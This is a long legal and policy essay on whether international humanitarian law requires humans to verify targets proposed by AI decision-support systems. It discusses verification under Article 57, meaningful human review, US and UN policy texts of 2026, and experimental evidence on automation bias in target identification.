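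The Yugoslavia tribunal applied the same approach to two sieges. Pavle Strugar's forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, and his defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence of this and found none. Dragomir Milošević, who succeeded Galić in command of the forces around Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals judges replied that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

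The best reply is that an objective can be large. An airfield or a barracks can be a single objective. The draft text of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons refers to personnel who determine "the specific target or group of targets", which implies that a group can be specific too. That is true if someone has picked out its members, as when a pilot has a tank formation in view. The category "enemy tanks" is different because it includes vehicles that nobody has seen yet, and software will mistakenly place some tractors in it. The premise therefore still holds, but it leaves open where one objective ends and the next begins.

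### The four elements of verification

The attacker must verify each target. Sari divides this verification into four elements, which are easiest to see in the example of the warehouse that may hold rockets.

- **Information gathering.** Analysts collect drone video and intercepted calls which suggest that lorries are delivering rockets.
- **Reliability assessment.** They ask how old the video is, whether the source has been right before, and whether the enemy might be staging the deliveries.
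- **Legal characterisation.** Someone applies Article 52 to those facts and decides whether the warehouse is a military objective, and whether any other rule protects it.
- **Individuation.** The crew confirms that the building in its sights is that warehouse and not a similar one in the next street.

In NATO's cycle, quality control covers most of the reliability assessment, the Target Validation Board makes the legal characterisation, and positive identification completes individuation. The board works from a file, sometimes weeks before the strike, so its approval cannot complete verification. Sari concludes that verification continues until someone or something has identified the specific target about to be hit. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also provide that putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify, and the British manual gives the example of a headquarters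 that stops being a military objective once the formation using it deploys elsewhere.

The elements can fail separately. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners mistook it for another building. Individuation failed, not legal characterisation, since nobody had decided that an embassy was a lawful target. Wolf uses the case to argue that the duty must cover identification as well as legal status, because careless identification would otherwise undo careful legal work. In the Minab strike, the reliability assessment appears to have failed. As far as is known, the missiles hit the place the file described, but the file was years out of date.

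An army can share some of this work between targets. It can characterise a kind of object once, and it can assess a common source once, such as a database that supplies a thousand files, although a mistake there would affect all of them. However efficient the staff, individuation still requires at least one determination for each target, because confirming the location of one launcher does not establish what the next object is.

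### Must a human make the determination?

The fourth step of the argument, that a human must make this determination, is the most contested. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the leading defence. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states and armed groups, as abstract entities, can apply the law only through people. The people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must therefore determine whether it is lawful, and these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In the ICRC's view, machines may perform technical tasks but may not decide whether an object is a military objective, because the legal definitions call for judgements of context and value that no formula fully captures.

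The paper covers autonomous weapons and excludes decision-support systems. But it starts from the premise that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement, which would seem to apply equally to an officer working through a list of targets proposed by software.

Even so, the ICRC accepts that an operator may activate a weapon without knowing which radar or warship it will strike, provided that he has assessed in advance the lawfulness of every strike it could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. He can do this only under strict limits on targets, place and duration. The ICRC considers such an assessment difficult if not impossible when the targets are people, because a person's status can change in moments, for instance by surrender. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its position thus requires a human legal judgement covering every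 strike, but it requires a person to examine every target only where circumstances vary too much to judge beforehand.

Sari objects that an operator cannot verify a target when the ICRC says he must, at the activation of an autonomous weapon, because no specific target exists yet. Anyone who reserves all legal determinations to humans must then either conclude that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful or give up the claim that machines may never make such determinations. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the first conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari takes the second option.

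The ICRC could answer that a person makes the legal judgement in advance and the machine only matches what it senses to a profile, which is a technical task. Sari replies that this matching is part of verification, and that its technical and legal sides can't be clearly separated. He seems right, but the separation is clearer for some systems than for others. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area searching for enemy air-defence radar, detects the emission that makes its target a military objective, and according to its manufacturer it aborts the attack if the radar stops emitting. A munition that recognises vehicles by learned visual features relies on proxies, so its reliability depends on how closely those features track the legal category. The reported scoring of Gaza's residents relied on much weaker proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, which do not make anyone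 a fighter. Someone still has to decide whether a person with a high score is one.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) records the textual argument that only people can implement humanitarian law because its drafters expected people to carry it out. The paper also argues that a minimum of human agency must remain, and that data fusion and intelligence analysis often determine which target is hit. If that is right, a human decision at the end of the process may come too late to supply the judgement that matters.

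The drafters' expectations do not settle the question. Their 1973 commentary mentioned reconnaissance by technical means, but no machine of the time could have proposed a legal conclusion, so they had no reason to permit or forbid machines to do so. Sari adds that the equally authentic French text uses the phrase "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", which he reads as not limited to natural persons, though a pronoun is weak evidence. Damian Copeland, a lawyer whom Sari cites, makes a stronger textual point for the other side: the Protocol requires civilian status to be presumed in case of "doubt", and doubt is a human state of mind. Sari answers that a system gives effect to the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. He treats whether that level is high enough as a question about the system's quality.

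*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for autonomous systems, notes that states have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. A human must therefore answer for a decision, but it does not follow that the same person must perform every step. A general, for example, answers for reports from patrols he never joined. American policy asks that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over ...", which does not require them to inspect each target. The expert group's June 2026 draft calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari observes that this could mean that a human must make each assessment, or only that a human must be answerable for it.

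Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari argues that if a human check is feasible and would give more confidence in the result than a machine check, a person must do it, other things being equal. He would permit full delegation only where the system can verify targets reliably enough and the military benefit of using it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. He has in mind cases where human involvement would delay an attack so long that it lost almost all its military advantage.

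This condition matters more for decision-support systems than for the weapons Sari was writing about. His objection to the ICRC depends on there being no specific target when the human makes the last decision. But an officer using a decision-support system has a specific target, given as a name or a set of coordinates, and often has time to look further. The school at Minab had stood in the same place for years. Under Sari's own test, a person had to check that file if checking was feasible and would have made verification more reliable, and both seem likely.

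The argument therefore needs a weaker fourth step, that a human must make the determination wherever this is feasible and improves the determination. Software-generated lists of buildings and people still require human review in most cases, but the requirement now depends on evidence that reviewers catch the software's mistakes. An officer who confirms every proposal without adding information does not improve verification, so his presence would not satisfy the duty.

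Proportionality is a stronger reason to require a human. Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems cannot make the value judgements the rule requires. He sees three ways to handle this in an autonomous weapon: a human can make the assessment from data the weapon sends back, the weapon can attempt the assessment itself, or it can break off whenever civilians might be harmed. The third option avoids the proportionality judgement but makes the weapon less useful, especially in towns, where almost any strike risks damaging civilian property. An attack on a family home requires the assessment, so with present technology a person has to make it.

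### One attack or many

Proportionality applies to each "attack", so the number of assessments required depends on how many attacks there are. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but this definition does not establish where one attack ends. Forty bombs dropped on forty houses in one night could count as forty attacks or one.

The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge, but for autonomous weapons it proposes that each selection and engagement of a specific person or object is a separate attack, even if the weapon strikes that target several times. This narrow reading suits the purpose of the rules, since civilians near one house are no safer because the street around another is empty. States that read "attack" more broadly also have an argument, because soldiers plan strikes together and the value of one may depend on the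 rest. Many of these states assess military advantage from the attack "considered as a whole". That phrase affects how an attacker values the operation, but it does not remove the duty to verify targets. Article 57 uses the plural "objectives", so even if forty strikes form one attack, the attacker must verify that each of the forty objectives is military.

Article 51(5)(a) limits merging more directly. It prohibits as indiscriminate any bombardment, by any method or means, that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as one when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The drafters were reacting to area bombing, in which air forces targeted a whole industrial district because it contained several factories and rail yards. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the same prohibition, so it also applies to states outside the Protocol.

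This rule by itself probably does not forbid a commander to approve forty targets with one signature. It governs bombardment, and a commander who signs one list but sends a separately aimed bomb to each address has not bombed the neighbourhood as a single objective. The rule also does not cover targets outside populated areas. If a list turns out to contain civilians, the rules on verification and distinction apply instead.

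A critic could reply that an attack begins with planning, so officers who make one finding for a whole list of forty objectives have already treated them as one. This argument stretches the word "bombardment", but it identifies a real danger. If the file records only that a district is full of militants, the army is likely to attack the district as a whole, and levelling it on that basis is what the article prohibits. Under the article, an attacker in a town may not count several objectives as one for convenience. That supports verifying each target separately, though it does not establish who must verify them.

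### The Israeli targeted killings judgment

The best-known court ruling that requires individual examination comes from Israel's Supreme Court. The government had a policy of killing people it believed were planning or committing terrorist attacks, and the strikes sometimes killed bystanders. An Israeli human rights group, the Public Committee against Torture, challenged the policy. In December 2006, Justices Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch held in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (HCJ 769/02) that customary law permits some of these killings and prohibits others.

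In *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, Israel's High Court began with the law of international armed conflict, according to the summary published by the United Nations. The government argued that terrorists were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*, the court rejected this and held that the suspects remained civilians, who could be targeted only while taking a direct part in hostilities.

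Under that holding, a person loses protection through what he does, and only for as long as he does it. Each person must therefore be examined individually, because being on a list of suspects does not establish that he may be attacked today. The court described two clear cases. Someone who takes part once and then breaks away regains his protection, while someone who has made an armed organisation his home and commits one attack after another does not regain it by resting in between. The court considered the law unsettled for the many people between these extremes, and saw no alternative to examining each case.

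It set four conditions:

- The army must have well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it bears a heavy burden of proof.
- It may not kill him if less harmful means, such as arrest, are available.
- The expected harm to civilians must not be disproportionate to the military advantage.
- An independent investigation must follow the attack.

The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings* reports that Barak concluded a killing is lawful if it meets all four conditions. Three of them apply before anyone fires, so an investigation afterwards cannot replace them.

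The judgment binds the Israeli state and is only persuasive authority elsewhere. The court based its preference for arrest on Israeli domestic law and thought arrest especially practical under occupation, where the army controls the area, so this condition may not apply to an air campaign. The central holding also depends on treating the suspects as civilians. A state that regards every active member of an armed group as a lawful target does not have to examine each man's recent conduct, although it must still establish that he is a member. The court was considering planned operations against named individuals, and it required the military authorities to examine each case beforehand. The case did not raise the question of whether software could do part of that work.

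But the judgment's position on the quality of evidence is hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza, an account the Israeli military disputes. Confirming that a name belongs to a man does not verify anything about his activity.

### Forty tanks, one barracks and forty homes

Suppose a drone operator sees a column of forty enemy tanks on a desert road. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so one legal characterisation covers them all. The operator must still see each vehicle well enough to tell it from a bus or an ambulance travelling in the column, but one careful look at the video may be enough for all forty. If no civilians are nearby, one proportionality assessment is also enough. The commander can then approve the strike in a single decision without skipping anything the law requires. That changes if the column enters a town and the tanks park in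 different streets. Article 51(5)(a) then forbids the commander to bombard the district as one target, and the civilians at risk differ from street to street.

Suppose forty soldiers are asleep in a barracks. The building is one objective, and the attacker doesn't need to identify each soldier, because members of enemy armed forces are generally lawful targets by status. Any civilian cooks or cleaners count in the proportionality assessment. The reviewer has to establish that the building is still a barracks and where the military site ends. The boundary matters because a single database entry can cover an object that needs a separate finding, as it did with the school at Minab.

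The third list contains forty men whom software has flagged as members of an armed group, each at home with his family. They wear no uniform, and nothing learned about one of them establishes the status of another. Analysts can assess some of the evidence together if it comes from a common source or scoring method, but they have to check separately that the evidence matches each man and that he is in the house. The houses differ in how many children they hold and how close they are to their neighbours, and the value of killing a man depends on whether he is a courier or a commander. The law would let the officer in charge approve all forty attacks with one signature, but only after each target has been verified and the proportionality of each attack judged separately.

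## What makes a human review meaningful

If a person must check a proposed target wherever this is feasible and improves verification, the duty depends on whether the check does improve it. Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful" human control or review. The word comes from policy debates about autonomous weapons, and some governments have adopted it, but it does not appear in Additional Protocol I's rules on attacks. The British defence ministry promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" in a framework quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Neither phrase helps an officer decide whether he has examined a target file closely enough.

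The purpose of verification suggests a more practical definition: a review is meaningful to the extent that it would stop an unlawful strike. If the next proposed target were a family home with no military use, the test would be how likely the review, as staff actually carry it out, is to prevent the bombing. The reviewer's rank matters only insofar as it changes that likelihood.

A meaningful review requires the reviewer to refuse strikes on grounds that distinguish unlawful strikes from lawful ones. An officer who decided each file by coin toss would stop about half the unlawful strikes, but also about half the lawful ones. Confirming the target's identity is not enough, because a strike on a genuine fighter is still unlawful if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. The reviewer must therefore assess proportionality as well.

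Some advocates of human control would find this functional definition too narrow. They believe that, for moral reasons, a person should decide whether to kill, even if software makes fewer mistakes. The definition covers only what a reviewer contributes to keeping attacks lawful, so it does not address that claim.

### What a reviewer needs

Three things must happen before a review stops an unlawful strike. Something available to the reviewer must reveal the problem, the reviewer must notice it, and the refusal must hold. The chance of stopping the strike is the product of three probabilities:

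P(stopped) = P(revealed) × P(noticed, if revealed) × P(refusal holds, if noticed)

Suppose the available evidence would reveal 80% of unlawful targets, the reviewer notices half of those, and half of the reviewer's refusals prevent the strike. The review then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or one in five unlawful strikes. Because the terms multiply, the review stops no unlawful strikes if any one of them is zero.

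A reviewer's chance of discovering that the software's output is wrong depends mainly on whether they have information the system did not supply. That chance is small if they see only the output.

A meaningful review also depends on time and competence. The reviewer needs enough time to find new information and think about it. He must be able to read the evidence and apply the legal test, and it helps to know which civilians the software tends to mistake for fighters. Wolf gives the example of software trained on data in which most fighters come from one ethnic group and most civilians from another. If an army then uses it where the civilians belong to the fighters' group, the software may flag them for their appearance or dress. A reviewer trained to expect this would be more suspicious of such proposals. Wolf also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without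 enough independent checking. This bias can lead a reviewer to add to the software's errors instead of correcting them.

A reviewer needs the authority to refuse a strike without penalty. An officer who spots a mistake but expects a reprimand for delaying the strike may keep quiet. That authority is also meaningless if a superior can pass the file to a more compliant colleague.

The last condition, a record that others can check, lets a commander find out whether reviews are stopping any strikes, though it does little to stop the strike under review. Suppose a unit has approved 500 proposals in a row. The software may have been right every time, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the proposals. To tell which, an inspector would need to know what each reviewer examined, how long it took, and what reasons the reviewer gave for approving or refusing.

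### Wolf's two kinds of check

Wolf calls the fraction of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches the detection rate. He distinguishes two ways of catching them.

One form of human review is a plausibility test. The officer looks at the proposed target, and perhaps some of the data behind it, and judges whether it looks right. He may question a source or try to trace how the software reached its result. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could reconstruct the whole classification in the time military operations usually allow, because the software combines too many features. In practice the test relies on judgement, or even gut feeling.

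Alternatively, the officer can check the target for a feature that the system has not used and reject the proposal if that feature is missing.

Checking a target against evidence the software did not use can catch errors that a plausibility test cannot. Scoring software flags a civilian when his data resemble a fighter's, and an officer who looks at the same data will see the same resemblance. For example, a taxi driver may have changed phones three times and share a chat group with a known militant who is one of his regular customers. His file would look right to the officer because it contains the features that misled the software. Drone video of him carrying passengers all day is outside the file and might expose the mistake.

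A plausibility test is still useful against bad inputs. An attentive officer may notice that a photograph is eight years old, or that a clerk has combined two men with the same name into one record. The test works less well when everything in the file is accurate but the inference from it is wrong.

Checking for a new feature helps only if fighters show it more often than civilians do. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters and 100, or 10%, are civilians. If officers look again for a feature that the software already required, they will find it in everyone on the list, and the share of civilians will stay the same. Suppose they instead look for a new feature, such as a sighting at a military site within the past month, and find it for 540 of the fighters and five of the civilians. If they approve only those 545 people, the share of civilians falls to just under 1%,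 but they also reject 360 fighters. Wolf counts such missed targets, and the extra staff time, as military disadvantages that a state may weigh in deciding whether a precaution is feasible.

Checking a feature that the software did not use can still repeat the software's mistake. War may have forced many of the 100 civilians to change both their phones and their addresses. If the software relied on phone changes and an officer then checks for changes of address, he will find them and confirm the error. A good feature is rare among the civilians whom the software has already mistaken for fighters, who may be quite unlike civilians in general.

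### Four reviews compared

Officers reported that in Gaza they mainly checked that a target was male, an account the Israeli military disputes. Wolf treats this as a check on a feature the system has not used. The check takes little time or skill, but its value depends on what the software has learned. If the software ignored sex, and half of the 100 civilians on the list were women, the check would remove the 50 women and leave the 50 men. If the software had learned from its records that known fighters are men, few women would reach the list and the check would remove almost nobody. Either way, every civilian man stays on the list, and the officer learns nothing about the family in the house.

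A unit could still use the names it rejects to estimate, crudely, how many errors it is missing, provided it records them. If the software ignores sex, each woman on the list may mean that roughly one man is also there by mistake.

A reviewer who sees only a score, say 87 out of 100, has no new feature of the person to consider. He also cannot test whether the score is plausible because, as Wolf points out, he would need at least some of the underlying data. He can compare the score with the threshold, but the software has already done that. If he rejects everything below 90, he only raises the threshold. Training and more time would not help him, because the score alone does not show which people the software has misjudged.

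The third reviewer has independent imagery and ninety seconds per file, which could make for a good or poor review depending on the question. Ninety seconds may be plenty to notice that a recent image shows a playground where the file describes a barracks. It is probably too short to establish where a military compound ends or how many people live in the house next door. A picture of a roof also cannot show whether a man inside belongs to an armed group. Fatigue matters too, since at that pace the reviewer would get through 320 files in an eight-hour shift without a break.

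The effect of the ninety-second limit depends largely on what happens when time runs out. If an unresolved file goes back for more work, the army loses some targets, but the limit does not by itself endanger civilians. If the strike goes ahead unless someone objects, any question still unanswered is in effect decided in favour of attacking.

The fourth reviewer has an hour for each file, enough to request new video, question the analyst and consider proportionality, but he must meet a daily quota of approvals. If the quota is eight in an eight-hour shift, a single refusal leaves him short. He may notice more errors than the reviewer with ninety seconds but act on fewer. One of the officers interviewed about Gaza described similar pressure, saying that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. A quota of files examined would do less harm because refusals would count toward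 it. Commanders have good reasons to track output, such as deciding how many reviewers they need, but they can do so without rewarding approvals.

### The American standard

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, wrote a commentary on the new version, its first major update.

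The word "appropriate" sensibly allows the amount of human involvement to vary with the situation. A ship's gun firing at an incoming missile leaves seconds for human judgement, while a planned strike on a building may leave weeks. But the department itself decides how much is appropriate. The requirement also concerns a weapon's design, which may allow the operator to exercise judgement even when his orders leave no time for it. The Cove lists similar wording in British policy ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO's principles ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). None of these phrases would by itself rule out the reviewer who sees only a score.

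Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the definition of autonomous weapons quoted by DefenseScoop (2023) includes supervised systems that "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". An operator can override such a weapon, but it can engage targets without the operator's approval. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had already pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. That version required a demanding review by senior officials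 before anyone developed such a weapon, unless an exemption applied.

The directive binds only the defence department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, and urged the department to limit its use of waivers.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) set an early September deadline for a revision and called for yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the revision, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. The memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgement over the use of force. An update could meet this definition of controllability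 through supervision of the system as a whole, without anyone examining individual targets.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what safeguards would accompany any revision that limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement or shortened testing. Congress may also set its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

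### The expert group's text of September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026, its group of governmental experts finished three years of work by agreeing on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, describes the document as non-binding and says Washington sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement.

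Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts at the talks described what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. At the insistence of some states, including Russia and the United States, they also narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, and removed references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

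Some of these deletions affect how useful a review can be. Explainability helps a reviewer understand why a system chose a target, and traceability helps an investigator reconstruct the decision later. The agreed elements no longer mention either, though the general duty of verification may still require states to ensure both where feasible. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considers the text significantly weakened but still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

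### The November mandate and the dispute over binding rules

The convention's Seventh Review Conference took up the question in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

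As a compromise, states gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to one was "still open", Anews reported separately. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

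Supporters of a treaty argue that armies cannot reliably predict or limit the effects of some autonomous weapons, and that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for those effects. The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

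These weapons already fall under humanitarian law's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but states disagree about whether those rules require a human to make each legal determination. A binding text could settle the question for the states that joined it. Opponents of such a text maintain that existing law is adequate, and the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, which would let each state adopt its own answer.

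This process may not produce a strong text. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties favoured negotiations, but the experts still had to weaken their draft to reach consensus. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative forum. A treaty adopted there could go further, but it would not bind military powers that refused to join.

### How far these texts reach decision support

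The proposed instrument concerns autonomous weapons. Lavender, as officers described it, falls outside that class because a person approved each name. So does the Maven Smart System if, as American officials maintain, people make the targeting decisions. States could also use this boundary to avoid the rules by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon and calling it decision support. The expert group could prevent this by requiring that human intervention be able to change the outcome. Without such a test, having a reviewer who sees only a score might be enough to keep a system outside the instrument.

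Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap, because it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It would cover a target-recognition function on an armed drone, but probably not a program at headquarters that produces a list of names. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening it to any software agent that directs force, whether or not it is inside a munition. The proposal keeps the phrase "without further intervention by a human operator", so an officer's approval might still exempt a targeting tool. But CSIS also writes that it wants to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a death, which would be much broader.

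NATO's principles and the British policy cover AI in defence generally, so they extend to decision-support systems, though only in broad terms. The Senate bill would also set rules for military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Article 57 applies whatever tool an attacker uses, so a state cannot avoid the duty to verify targets by classifying its software as decision support.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 may be the most directly relevant document for American staffs. According to Bloomberg, it warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions, but does not provide them.

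## How many errors reviewers catch as volume rises

Armed forces do not normally publish how often their reviewers catch a wrong target, so any estimate has to rely on other evidence. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which cadets, students and members of the public judged images with advice from a machine, and from psychological research on people looking for things that rarely appear.

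### Wrong advice at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to advice from a machine that was often wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or under and had some university education. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

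In each round, participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, the last five of which were harder. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

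In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the correct answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2%. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets made this mistake 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, and it can also kill civilians. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner, but the crew rejected this and shot the aircraft down. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 45.1%.

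Those two percentages are probably too high. The researchers say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their counts are large enough to cover nearly every easier round with AI advice. They also counted advice as followed only if the participant switched. If a participant was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer, the researchers may have counted that as rejecting good advice.

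The cadets' advantage may come from their training, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, but neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for each person's group. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

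Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as fully tested, while the description made little difference to how often the public switched. Relying on such a description is useful if it is accurate, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

The 8.3% figure does not imply that cadets would catch 92% of wrong targets. Participants gave their own answer before hearing the advice, whereas a target reviewer usually starts with the machine's proposal. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI confirmed it, the researchers did not count this as following bad advice, but in a real review the reviewer would approve the wrong target. The test was also short and had no quota, and the AI was wrong half the time. Users would soon stop trusting a targeting program that performed so badly.

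### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from an earlier, larger study. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft test to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time.

Participants' willingness to follow an AI rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of the technology. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background switched their answers 20% of the time, those with somewhat more 25%, and those with the most 16%. They think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If the same is true of military staff, a brief introduction to a targeting tool might make them more deferential to it. But the study compared different people at one time and did not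 follow anyone through training.

The advice was right half the time, so switching was sometimes correct. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence for training than the switching rates, because it shows whether people followed the right advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The West Point results cast doubt on that assumption. Horowitz and Kahn's study also provides little evidence about time pressure. People switched more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last.

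### Advice on whether to kill

People deferred much more in an experiment where they could no longer see the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images in a row, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

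To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told them it could make mistakes. It agreed with them half the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of who was right.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 American adults in the second did so 67.3% of the time. The robot disagreed at random, and participants' first answers were usually right, so it was usually wrong when it contradicted them. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% among the students, and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the adults.

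The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine displayed its opinion in a text box, participants reversed their answers 65.1% of the time. When the robot agreed with them, they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was uninformative. A target reviewer might gain the same false confidence from software that appears to confirm a first impression.

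Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to resemble military procedure. It mainly tested memory, and the participants were neither soldiers nor analysts. It was not foolish for them to defer to the robot, since they were unsure what they had seen and the robot had said it was built to process such images. The task did resemble targeting in that nobody told participants whether their earlier answers had been right.

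The rates of 8% at West Point and 67% in Holbrook and colleagues' study differ partly because the studies counted different cases. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant, while the West Point estimate includes cases where the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. The West Point participants could also see enough detail to check the advice, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol. The behaviour of Holbrook's participants suggests how a reviewer might act when given a score and nothing to check it against.

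People may be warier of a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. Reviewers might therefore defer less on proportionality than on a target's identity. But this evidence is participants' own written accounts of their reasoning, and people do not always notice when they defer to a machine.

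One proposed remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues note that such measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in their own study, participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most changed it when the robot disagreed.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

If targeting software is fairly accurate, its reviewers are looking for uncommon errors. Psychologists have studied the same problem in radiologists looking for tumours and airport staff looking for weapons. They call what people are searching for a "target", but military reviewers are searching for proposals that should be refused, so "rare item" is clearer here.

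People miss rare items more often than common ones. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's team, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of items when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more when the item appears in 10% of images or fewer.

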